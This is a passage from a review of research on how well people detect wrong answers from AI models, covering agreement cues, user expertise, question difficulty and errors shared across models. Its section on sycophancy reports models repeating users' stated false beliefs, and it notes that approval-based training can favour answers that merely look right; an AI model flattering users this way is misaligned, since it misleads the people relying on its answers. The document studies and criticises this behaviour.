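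Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence that similarity affects how well people tell good advice from bad, but their own regression suggests that it does. Participants who disagreed with a human-like aid switched to its answer an estimated 47 percent of the time when it was right and 34 percent when it was wrong. With aids that erred on easy cases, they switched about 36 and 12 percent of the time, a significantly wider gap than with aids that erred at random. This makes sense if people keep answers they feel sure of, because these aids were wrong on cases where people had good reason to be sure.

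### Beliefs recorded before a language model's answer

To find out how much agreement matters with language models, researchers have to ask for the user's answer before showing the model's. In Experiment 1, participants chose their own answer after reading the model's explanation, so they may have just adopted the model's answer.

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate how likely various factual claims were to be true, before and after reading an AI response. The share of ratings on the same side as the AI rose from 63.3 to 80.0 percent. The AI was always correct, so accuracy rose by the same amount. But the result can't show whether people can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, because a reader who believed everything would have ended up agreeing with the AI, as would a reader who could spot every error. The researchers also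 excluded ten people who scored below 50 percent on these claims. Because the AI was never wrong, these people often ended up on the opposite side from it, so excluding them raised the final agreement rate.

The same participants also rated opinions, and the AI argued for their view about as often as against it. Agreement with the AI rose from 50.0 to 65.2 percent, so participants moved towards it even when there was no fact of the matter. They did so less readily than on facts, with a net change equal to about 30 percent of the initial disagreements about opinions, compared with nearly half of those about facts.

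People with stronger initial beliefs moved less and changed sides less often. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, predicts the same pattern, so it isn't necessarily a sign of stubbornness. If a source that is right 80 percent of the time affirms a claim, someone who gave the claim a 45 percent chance should now give it 77 percent, which changes which side they are on. Someone who began at 5 percent should move to only 17 percent.

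Agreement also depends on how a person reads the response. Participants misidentified which side the AI had taken in about one trial in ten, and did so more often when their initial belief was weak.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated the probability of each option before seeing GPT-4's answer, after seeing it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of the questions, so participants also saw wrong answers. Their first estimates favoured the right option only slightly, at a level equivalent to about 54 percent, so most of them had little prior belief for GPT-4 to agree or disagree with.

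Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answers rose from start to finish even when the answers were wrong, though it rose more when they were right. The research stage also increased their confidence in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. If they are right, participants were favouring a belief they had largely just taken from GPT-4. The rise in confidence doesn't establish the bias by itself, because someone who searches honestly and finds nothing against an answer has some reason to believe it more.

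Neither experiment compares users' confidence in answers that matched their first choice with their confidence in answers that didn't, separately for right and wrong answers. That comparison would put users' actual ratings in the four cells of the table for the 100 questions. However, asking users for a first answer may make them compare it with the model's more than they would in ordinary use. Researchers could measure that effect by asking only half of the participants for a first answer.

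### When the model adapts to the user's view

Many users tell a model what they think when they ask it a question. Its agreement is evidence that they are right only if it would have given the same answer without knowing their view. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested how stated beliefs affect answers by adding false ones to questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The false beliefs raised error rates both in the original models and in versions that the researchers had trained to sound warmer. The warm versions made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals on questions with a false belief, and about 7 points more on the plain questions. The five models included GPT-4o and are no longer current, so the size of the effect may be different today.

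To see how this sycophancy affects the cue, suppose the user in the first example states an answer to each of the 100 questions and the model repeats it on 50 of them, chosen at random. The model will be right on 30 of those and wrong on 20. It answers the other 50 as before, so they contribute half of each number in the original table.

| | Same answer | Different answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
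| Model right | 30 + 21 = 51 | 14 | 65 |
| Model wrong | 20 + 2 = 22 | 13 | 35 |

The model now agrees 73 times instead of 46, but it's right in only 70 percent of those agreements, down from 91. The AUC for using agreement to tell correct answers from incorrect ones falls from 0.73 to 0.58. If the model always repeated the user's answer, the AUC would be 0.5. But someone who judges advisers as Pescetelli and Yeung's participants did would trust the model more, because it agrees more often.

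Disagreement remains informative, since the model is still right in 52 percent of such cases. Users can keep agreement informative too by working out their own answer but leaving it out of the question, and by avoiding leading wording such as "Isn't it true that...?" This prevents the model from copying them, but the two may still agree because the model learned a misconception in training that the user happens to share.

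### Is agreement the real basis of users' judgments?

People may accept an answer that matches their beliefs because they treat the match as evidence, as in the calculations above, or because they want the answer to be true and judge it leniently, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Both lead to more trust in matching answers, so we can't distinguish them just by finding that people prefer agreement.

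The dot experiments suggest that agreement can increase trust even when people have no stake in the answer, since participants had no reason to care which box had more dots. They may still have enjoyed being told they were right. In the second experiment, agreement increased trust even among participants who received feedback and could have learned from it that some advisers who agreed with them less often were just as accurate. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest confirmation bias as a possible explanation. A more charitable explanation is that participants couldn't keep track of four advisers' records over hundreds of trials and used agreement to fill in what they had forgotten.

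A cleaner test would be to tell half of the users that the model was given their answer before it replied. Users who treat agreement as evidence should then give it less weight, while those who just like to be right would have no reason to. Researchers could also ask questions to which people expect an unwelcome answer, such as whether their team lost a particular final.

Agreement with prior belief is not the only basis for people's confidence in an answer. In Steyvers and colleagues' Experiment 2, readers' confidence in the same answer changed with the length of the explanation and the stated certainty, which prior belief can't explain. On subjects such as surgery or Lojban, most users have no firm belief to compare with the answer.

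The claim is more plausible for discrimination. Agreement alone would give an AUC of 0.57, close to what users achieved on the multiple-choice questions, and a long explanation didn't appear to help them more than a bare answer. Wording may mostly affect readers' overall confidence, and readers may rely mainly on their own beliefs to tell right answers from wrong. The 0.57 estimate assumes independent errors and takes its 35 percent figure from different people, so it shows only that agreement could be enough to explain users' discrimination.

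Users' AUC on the trivia questions was 0.592. If they relied on agreement alone, and their wrong answers almost never matched GPT-4o's, they must have been able to answer about 18 percent of the questions themselves (2 × 0.592 − 1). Researchers could check this by giving the same 336 questions to similar people without the model. If those people got 40 percent right, agreement would have allowed an AUC of about 0.70, which would mean users failed to use much of what they knew.

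## What the user's own knowledge adds

Steyvers and colleagues found almost no evidence that people who know more about a subject are better at picking out wrong answers, as they should be if they judge an answer largely by comparing it with their own. At the end of the experiments, participants estimated what share of similar questions they would get right in each of the ten MMLU subjects. On GPT-3.5's answers, people who estimated above 50 percent in a subject had an AUC of 0.600, and the rest had 0.579. The Bayes factor was below 1, so the data did not support a real difference. Calibration error was also nearly the same, at 0.289 and 0.292, and expertise had no effect with PaLM2 either.

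However, these were people's own estimates of their knowledge, which nobody tested. Someone who judged the model's answers only by whether they matched their own, and whose errors were independent of the model's, would have an AUC of 0.600 if they got 40 percent of the questions right and 0.579 if they got 37 percent. The people who rated themselves higher may have known hardly any more than the others.

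People can be very poor at rating their own knowledge. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 people to rate their knowledge of machine learning from 1 to 5 and then tested them. Low scorers' self-ratings were spread almost evenly across the five levels, and more low scorers claimed to be experts than medium or high scorers did. The result looks worse than it is because the researchers chose participants partly to get a spread of self-ratings, and 92 of the 175 were low scorers. Even so, a self-described expert in this sample was more likely to have a low score than a high one.

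### Spotting an error without knowing the right answer

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer as their own 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, but the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions, so they would have done slightly better by always keeping its answer.

The model was right about half the time overall but less often on the answers users changed, so their choices weren't random. If keeping an answer counts as accepting it, users accepted about 86 percent of the right answers and 78 percent of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.29. The AUC of 0.59 in Experiment 1 corresponds to a similar d′ of 0.32.

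Participants also knew something about the right answers. Of every 100 model answers they changed, 61 had been wrong, and participants replaced 33 of those 61 (54 percent) with the right option. Guessing among the other three options would have been right only a third of the time. But the other 39 answers they changed had been right, so they lost more right answers than they gained.

Suppose the model's answer has a probability p of being right and, when it is wrong, the user picks the right alternative with probability k. Changing the answer pays only if:

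k × (1 − p) > p, or p < k ÷ (1 + k)

With a k of 0.54, participants should have changed only answers with less than a 35 percent chance of being right. The answers they changed had been right 39 percent of the time. The threshold would be 50 percent for someone who always knew the right alternative and 25 percent for someone who guessed.

This explains why, when Steyvers and colleagues matched the hedges in explanations to model confidence, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones but their final answers were no more accurate. The model picks the option it assigns the highest probability, so on a four-option question its confidence in that option is at least 25 percent. If that confidence is well calibrated, a user who can only guess should never change the answer, however doubtful it sounds. At a confidence of 30 percent, a guess among the other options would be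 right only 23 percent of the time. A warning helps such a user only if they can do something else, such as look the answer up or leave the question blank.

### Knowing the answer to a particular question

Someone who is weak at physics may still know what happens when two carts stick together, so a rating for a whole subject can miss what a person knows about a particular problem. In its experiment with Indian entrance exam problems, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* measured participants' knowledge separately for each problem. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the answer immediately, might be able to solve the problem given more time, or couldn't solve it. Those who said they knew the answer also had to give it before seeing the AI's.

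The paper reports the share of verdicts that were right and the share of accepted answers that were wrong, for each level of familiarity and each type of explanation. These percentages are precise enough to work out the counts behind them, and a set of whole-number counts reproduces them all and each group's overall acceptance rate. Adding the counts across the five groups gives the following rates.

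| What participants said | Judgments | Correct acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I know the answer immediately | 96 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 1.44 | −0.47 |
| I might solve it given more time | 468 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.36 | −0.20 |
| I cannot solve it | 420 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.30 | −0.33 |

People who said they knew the answer were far better than others at judging whether the AI's answer was correct, with a d′ equivalent to an AUC of about 0.85. People who thought they might be able to solve the problem did almost no better than those who said they couldn't. The difference in d′ between the first two groups was 1.1, more than three standard errors if the judgments are treated as independent. They weren't fully independent, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

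Some of the apparent benefit of users' own knowledge probably comes from the problems themselves, because problems that people can answer at once tend to be easier and the AI's errors on them may be more obvious. People who were sure they knew the answer still accepted 40 percent of the AI's wrong answers. Some of them may have made the same mistake as the AI, but the paper doesn't report how often their own answers were right.

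The paper also draws conclusions about which explanation suits which user. For example, it finds that people who knew the answer did best with no explanation, giving the right verdict 80 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent when they saw arguments for and against. The second figure comes from only 13 verdicts, 8 of them right, which is too few to justify choosing an explanation format.

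### Judging an argument one could not have produced

People mostly ask questions they can't answer themselves. They may still be able to follow a solution they couldn't have written and notice a step that doesn't work. This ability is different from knowing the answer, and the same counts can be used to test it roughly.

When people did not claim to know the answer, those who saw only the AI's answer did no better than chance, accepting 52 percent of the right answers and 58 percent of the wrong ones. Those who saw any of the four kinds of explanation accepted 70 percent of the right answers and 53 percent of the wrong ones. Their d′ was 0.43, against −0.15 without an explanation.

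This is better evidence that explanations help than the comparison of whole groups in the section on explanations. By chance, people in the answer-only group already knew the answer in 35 of 192 judgments, compared with 11 to 24 in each of the other groups. That raised the group's score and hid part of the benefit of explanations. The difference in d′ is about two and a half standard errors, but the comparison was made after the fact and again treats repeated judgments by the same people as independent. A d′ of 0.43 is also low, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.62.

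Long explanations didn't appear to help readers in Steyvers and colleagues' Experiment 2, but many of those questions were on professional subjects that lay people had never studied. The exam participants had at least some grounding in mathematics and science. Perhaps readers need to know enough to follow the steps of an explanation to benefit from it, even if they couldn't have worked out those steps themselves.

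General skill with mathematics and machine learning may help too. Suresh and colleagues had participants identify similar-looking animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and compare the sizes of crowds, with recommendations from image-recognition systems. When the recommendation was wrong, the 19 people who had scored highly on both mathematics and machine learning did better than three of the four other groups. This couldn't have been because they knew more about the animals, since people with more technical knowledge were no better at either task without recommendations.

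Some evidence suggests that technical knowledge helped people interpret the system's uncertainty. For some wrong animal recommendations, the system had given both animals low and nearly equal probabilities. People with high mathematics scores rejected these recommendations more often if they had watched a video showing the probabilities, while people with low scores rejected them less often if they had watched it. Only one of these differences was statistically reliable, and only barely. The paper also doesn't report how often each group accepted correct recommendations, so the 19 high scorers may have been more suspicious of all of them.

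### What specialists notice and what they miss

Experts should already know many of the answers and be able to follow the arguments for the rest. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had experts judge answers about material they knew about as well as possible. Ten scientists and engineers, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, each chose three papers they had written and asked 12 questions about them. A system built on Mixtral-8x7B, a fairly small open model, answered using passages from the papers. The experts first said what was wrong with the answers in their own way, then reviewed them again using a list of 34 questions about particular types of error.

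| Type of error | Experts who reported it unaided | Experts who reported it with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Left out important references | 2 | 3 |
| Ignored a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

Without the list, all ten experts noticed some omission, but nearly all of them missed invented citation details, such as false author names, journals or page numbers. Only one expert set out to check the citations, and another noticed a mistake in their own name. With the list, eight experts found such errors according to the paper's table, although the paper's text mentions only five.

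These are counts of people, not detection rates. Each expert saw different answers, and some experts may have had no false citations to find. The list also always came second, so some of the improvement may have come from rereading the answers. The study didn't measure false alarms either, and working through 34 questions about possible errors may lead people to see errors that aren't there.

The pattern still makes sense. Authors know what their papers argue, so they notice a false statement about the main finding, but an invented page number is easier to miss because few could recite the publication details of everything they cite. Many of these experts also may not have known that language models invent such details.

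Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because the reader has to remember what should have been there. One answer correctly listed the four measurements that researchers had made on a set of microphones, but left out the sound level and frequency used for calibration. The results are hard to interpret without those details. One of those researchers would notice the omission at once, but an engineer from a neighbouring field might think the answer was complete because everything in it is true.

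Knowledge of a neighbouring field can make a wrong answer easier to believe. When asked about "BVI noise", the system expanded the abbreviation to "Boundary Value Problem" and discussed one kind of sound source. The correct expansion is "Blade Vortex Interaction", noise from helicopter rotors that involves a different kind of source. Anyone with a technical degree will have heard of boundary value problems, and the rest of the answer was consistent with the mistake. One of the experts similarly worried that readers who hadn't studied a paper closely wouldn't know when the system had left out an important part. The study didn't test such readers, so we don't know how quickly people get worse at detecting errors outside their speciality.

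Programmers can also check an answer by running the code. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) describes an experiment in which 12 people with programming experience, most of them students, judged ChatGPT's answers to questions from a programming forum. They could search the web and read documentation, but not look up the original answer or ask ChatGPT the same question. They also saw a human programmer's answer to each question, and four of them compared the two to decide which made more sense. Even so, they failed to identify wrong answers 39 percent of the time.

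Half of the participants blamed their lack of expertise for the errors they missed, but the researchers found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors. This is weak evidence against an effect. The participants rated only 56 ChatGPT answers in total, and not all of those were wrong, so the test could easily have missed a substantial difference. The paper also doesn't report how often participants rejected correct answers, so it can't show how well they distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

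More than half of the wrong answers in the paper's larger sample contained conceptual errors, often because ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. In one case, a programmer asked why the file upload area on a web page wasn't working, and ChatGPT gave advice about file paths and server settings instead of the page itself. To catch this kind of error, the reader has to know the programming language and also keep the original problem in mind while reading plausible advice about a different one. The scientists came across it too. One asked how a type of lens element is made and got a largely true account of its properties instead.

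### Better judgment or more suspicion?

Experts may reject more wrong answers because they reject more answers overall, including correct ones. The clearest examples of both better judgment and greater suspicion come from medicine.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 96 lay readers each read ten medical questions with answers from doctors or from GPT-3, a model that is now very old, and said whether each answer was valid. They accepted 95 percent of the AI answers that physicians had rated as highly accurate and 87 percent of those with low ratings. These rates give a d′ of 0.52 and a c of −1.39, so the readers told good answers from poor ones about as well as lay people in other experiments, but were extremely willing to accept both.

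Four physicians had rated each answer, and one with three verdicts of "maybe" and one of "yes" counted as low accuracy, so a low-accuracy answer wasn't necessarily wrong. The physicians also seem to have known that the answers came from an AI, which may have affected their ratings. In a side study, three of them rated AI answers as less accurate than doctors' answers, while six other physicians who didn't know the source found no reliable difference. If knowing the source made the original raters too strict, some of the low-rated answers were fine, and the lay readers were right to accept them.

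The side study compared physicians' average ratings for the two sources, so it can't show whether the label made them better at spotting bad answers. It also had only nine participants, with different people in each condition. But one would expect suspicion alone to lower ratings for everything with an AI label.

A study of radiologists provides better evidence that experience improves judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes this study, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review reports how often the radiologists gave the correct rating after correct suggestions and after wrong ones. Radiologists who gave a wrong rating after a wrong suggestion may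 not have been following it, so the false acceptance rates below are upper limits and the d′ values are lower limits.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct acceptance rate | False acceptance rate, at most | d′, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.0 |
| Moderate | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.8 |

Experienced radiologists resisted many more of the wrong suggestions than inexperienced ones did, without rejecting more of the right ones, so they weren't merely more suspicious. The inexperienced radiologists, though trained professionals, may have been unable to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating after 55 percent of the wrong suggestions. The suggestions were categories on a rating scale, not written explanations, so the results may not carry over to language models.

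Other medical research has similar findings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often than their colleagues do. It also describes a simulated diagnosis experiment in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice. But people who rarely agree with wrong outputs may have good judgment or may just be suspicious of AI outputs in general.

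A physician who is too suspicious of a model also loses the benefit of its correct advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model as well as their usual resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, which wasn't a reliable difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The trial tested only access to a model, so it can't show whether the physicians rejected good suggestions or never asked the questions that would have produced them.

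## Question difficulty and where the errors fall

Even specialists can catch only the errors they know enough to recognise, and a model's errors may fall mostly on questions that its users can't judge. This is partly because questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too, and because obvious errors may disappear first as models improve. Training a model on people's approval can also favour answers that look right, because people can't mark down an error they don't notice.

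### How the share of unnoticed errors can rise

Suppose users ask an older model and a newer one the same 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. With both models, they notice 75 percent of the errors on easy questions but only 20 percent of those on hard ones.

| Model and questions | Wrong answers | Noticed | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, 60 easy questions | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Older model, 40 hard questions | 20 | 4 | 16 |
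| Older model, all 100 | 32 | 13 | 19 |
| Newer model, 60 easy questions | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Newer model, 40 hard questions | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Newer model, all 100 | 19 | 6 | 13 |

Accuracy rises from 68 to 81 percent with the newer model, but the share of errors that users miss also rises, from 59 percent (19 of 32) to 68 percent (13 of 19). This share rises because the newer model makes fewer of the errors that users were good at catching, not because users have become worse at judging either kind of question.

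Users are still better off with the newer model because they miss 13 errors instead of 19. But an experiment that pooled all the questions would make them look like worse judges. If they accept 80 percent of the right answers from each model, their d′ falls from 0.60 to 0.36.

The unnoticed share rises here because errors on easy questions fall by two thirds, while errors on hard questions fall by only a quarter. If the newer model had still made 12 errors on easy questions but only 10 on hard ones, the unnoticed share would have dropped to 50 percent (11 of 22). The argument therefore depends on which questions models improve on.

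### Where earlier models improved

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 32 models from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and the open scientific project BLOOM. The models date from 2020 to 2023 and did not use web search or the long reasoning of later systems, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

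The questions came from five kinds of task. Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, which represented the percentage of people who would fail it, as estimated by participants in a first survey. For most tasks, the researchers calculated the score from a feature that matched people's expectations, such as the number of carried digits in a sum or letters in an anagram. They put each question to the models in 15 phrasings, because a model might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed at "3913 + 92 =".

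In a second survey, participants judged the models' answers. The last column of the table shows where they rarely mistook a wrong answer for a correct one.

| Task | Example | Difficulty of the example | Safe range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 24,427 + 7,120 | 35 | Easy sums only |
| Anagrams | Unscramble "ngiotuq" (quoting) | 50 | Wider than for sums |
| Geography | The largest city less than 27 km from Toronto | 92 | None |
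| Science | The speed of light in a moving block of glass | 72 | None |
| Transforming text | Extract the domain from an email address | 39 | None |

Users would be safest with a model that got everything right up to some level of difficulty and failed only above it, because they could learn where that level was. Zhou and colleagues call how close a model comes to this ideal "difficulty concordance". Concordance requires more than a correlation between accuracy and difficulty. If a model gets 85 percent of easy questions right and 20 percent of hard ones, its accuracy is strongly related to difficulty, but none of its answers are safe to accept unchecked.

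Accuracy fell as difficulty rose on all five tasks, but the models made errors at almost every level of difficulty. The main exception was GPT-4, which answered science questions almost perfectly up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones. No LLaMA model got 60 percent right even at the easiest level.

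The first visible failures to disappear in these models were non-answers, rather than errors on easy questions. Zhou and colleagues sorted responses into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", which covers refusals, evasions and text that didn't answer the question. Early models gave many avoidant responses. GPT-4 gave almost none, and plausible wrong answers had replaced many of them. Models also didn't avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones.

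Much of the early models' avoidance was irrelevant text rather than caution, but users could still tell from it that the model had failed. Suppose an early model gets 10 of 40 hard questions right, gives no usable answer to 20 and gets 10 wrong, while a later model gets 20 right and 20 wrong. Accuracy doubles, but if users notice a fifth of the wrong answers, the number of unnoticed errors also doubles, from 8 to 16.

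Participants in the second survey, most of them not experts, marked each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people could recognise hard questions but didn't reject more of the answers to them, even though the models made more errors on those questions.

A range of difficulty can be unsafe because the model often fails there or because people miss its failures. On easy questions, such as extracting a domain from an email address, the model's error rate probably mattered a good deal, and that rate has since changed. The safe ranges in the table are therefore not a guide to current models.

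### Errors on easy questions in newer models

Many apparent errors on easy questions are due to faults in the tests. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked samples from 15 older tests, including school arithmetic and reading comprehension, and removed or corrected the faulty questions. On most of the tests, these faults accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

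On most tasks, however, none of the leading models of January 2025 got every remaining question right. One question was about someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which went badly because "it got full of ink". Most of the models wrongly answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

Later models still fail at some things that people find easy, especially with images. *ActiveVision*, a test described in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), includes tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96 percent on the test, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved about 11 percent of the problems (9 of 85). Users could catch counting errors by doing the count themselves, but they have usually asked the model in order to avoid that work.

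Errors can also be hard to see on tasks that people find easy. The puzzles in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) required solvers to find words that fit a spelling rule. Models missed everyday words that people found easily, such as "data" and "papa", more than 92 percent of the time. Someone reading a list of valid words may not notice that a common one is missing.

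Faults in the tests can make models look worse than they are on hard questions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that faulty questions or answer keys accounted for 63 percent of the error cases its experts audited. An experiment that used such questions would count some users as fooled when they had accepted a correct answer.

### Errors that several models share

Different models often make the same mistakes, so a user who can't judge an answer may not catch an error by asking a second model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to MMLU's four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures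 were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

The random baseline is too low because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone. Faulty answer keys also inflate the overlap, since two models that both give the true answer will seem to make the same error. This could partly explain why more accurate models agree more, because faults in the key make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

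Suppose a user checks one model's answers against a second model's, and each model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4 questions and give the same wrong answer on about 1, so comparing them exposes about 19 of the first model's 20 errors. If instead both are wrong on 12 questions and give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those, or about 7, the comparison exposes only about 13 errors. The AUC for using agreement to predict correctness falls from 0.87 to 0.77. The second model is still useful, but 9 percent of the answers on which the two agree are wrong, compared with 2 percent when errors are independent.

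Asking many models doesn't reliably show a user which answer is correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 models were each right 75 percent of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 models tested was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a user wouldn't know which one to believe.

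*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Forecasts aren't the best test of shared misconceptions, though, because when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters err in the same direction.

Shared errors also occur among models that are almost always right. In February 2026, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik gave five models from different companies, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, 100 questions in both English and Turkish (*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, 2026). Of the 1,000 answers, 977 were correct. Five questions received two or more wrong answers, and in each case all the wrong answers were the same option.

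There were only five questions, and some of the repeated errors may come from one model answering in both languages. But two of the questions received five wrong answers each. Each model answered each question twice, so at least three of the five models must have got each of those two questions wrong.

One of the two questions asked for the smallest human chromosome. All the wrong answers named chromosome 22, but the correct answer is 21. A user who remembers that chromosomes are numbered roughly from largest to smallest would probably make the same mistake and see the model's answer as confirmation.

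The other was about a woman whose mother carries the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, so that her own chance of carrying it starts at 1/2. She has three unaffected sons. If she is a carrier, the chance that all three would be unaffected is 1/8, and if she isn't, it is practically 1. Her chance of being a carrier is therefore:

(½ × ⅛) ÷ (½ × ⅛ + ½) = 1/9

Users who know this method can check the answer in a minute, but others have no way to tell whether it is right. If they had asked another model, it would often have given the same wrong option.

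### Declining to answer

A model could keep some of these errors from users by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. The prompt in the genetics test asked for only a letter, and all 23 wrong answers gave one without any sign of doubt. Tests in which the model is free to decline would give better evidence of whether it does so.

A model can decline the questions it would get wrong only if something in it distinguishes them from the rest. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), language models rated the difficulty of problems from a graduate economics exam without solving them, and answered them separately. The ratings correlated only weakly with success (−0.19). Accuracy was about 67 percent in each of the two quarters of problems rated easiest, 59 percent in the next quarter and 38 percent in the quarter rated hardest.

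The models could therefore identify the hardest problems but not sort the rest by difficulty. Given 100 problems split into four equal groups by rating, they would get 42 wrong. Declining to answer the 25 rated hardest would prevent about 15 of those errors but also lose about 10 correct answers. Of the 75 remaining answers, 27 (36 percent) would still be wrong. Confidence scores computed after a model has answered may predict errors better than these ratings, which the models gave without attempting the problems.

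### Difficulty as a warning

Users may be able to use difficulty as a warning even when they can't judge the answer itself. As errors concentrate on hard questions, they become easier to predict from the question, although they are harder to notice in the text. In the example with 60 easy and 40 hard questions, suppose a user ignores the answers and rates every answer to an easy question above every answer to a hard one. With the older model, 71 percent of the right answers and 38 percent of the wrong ones are to easy questions, which gives an AUC of 0.67. With the newer model, the figures are 69 and 21 percent and the AUC is 0.74, about the same as for GPT-3.5's own confidence in Experiment 1.

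Question difficulty can help users spot wrong answers only if the same questions are hard for people and for the model. Zhou and colleagues found that this was largely true on all five tasks. *The Shared Word* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Dutch word puzzles. Aya Expanse 32B, an open model, solved 47 percent of the puzzles for which all three human judgments were correct and 18 percent of those for which all three were wrong. But the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the puzzles for which all three were wrong, so a user who rejected its answers to these puzzles would usually have been mistaken.

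Other research finds no relationship between how hard a question is for people and how often models get it wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for people, and its success was unrelated to how many people had failed each problem. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports that language models grading pupils' short answers didn't reliably do worse on questions where human graders disagreed. But graders may disagree because the marking scheme is vague, so their disagreement is a doubtful measure of difficulty.

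The range of difficulty may explain some of the conflict. Zhou and colleagues' sums ranged from one digit to 100 digits, so the hardest were far beyond a school mathematics test. Difficulty would be a better warning of errors across such a wide range than among questions of roughly the same level.

Models can't yet be relied on to warn users that a question is difficult. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared models' estimates of question difficulty with students' results. The correlation was 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1, and the models' estimates matched one another more closely than they matched the results.

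### What people expect a model to find hard

People seem to expect a model to struggle where a person would. Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT would solve particular mathematics problems and 222 others to predict whether a randomly chosen person would. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants' estimates of the chance of success fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and 6.5 for a person. Participants expected difficulty to affect ChatGPT less than it affects people, but ChatGPT's actual results were unrelated to how difficult the problems were for people.

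They also drew conclusions from single results as if they were judging a person. A success on a hard problem raised their expectations more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy problem lowered them more. This makes sense for a human student, since someone who can do calculus can nearly always add. With a model, the same reasoning could lead a user who has seen it solve a hard problem to stop checking its counting.

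In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, then saw whether their choice succeeded. The AI was right 66 percent of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people were right on 78 percent of the easy ones and 23 percent of the hard ones. The best policy was to give easy problems to people and hard ones to the AI, which would succeed on 72 percent of an equal mixture, compared with 66 percent for using the AI throughout. After 60 choices, 34 percent of participants still chose the AI for everything when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15 percent when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

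Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same kind of inference across 79 tasks. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments and trained a small language model to predict how people's expectations would change. They compared the predicted expectations with the answers of eight models.

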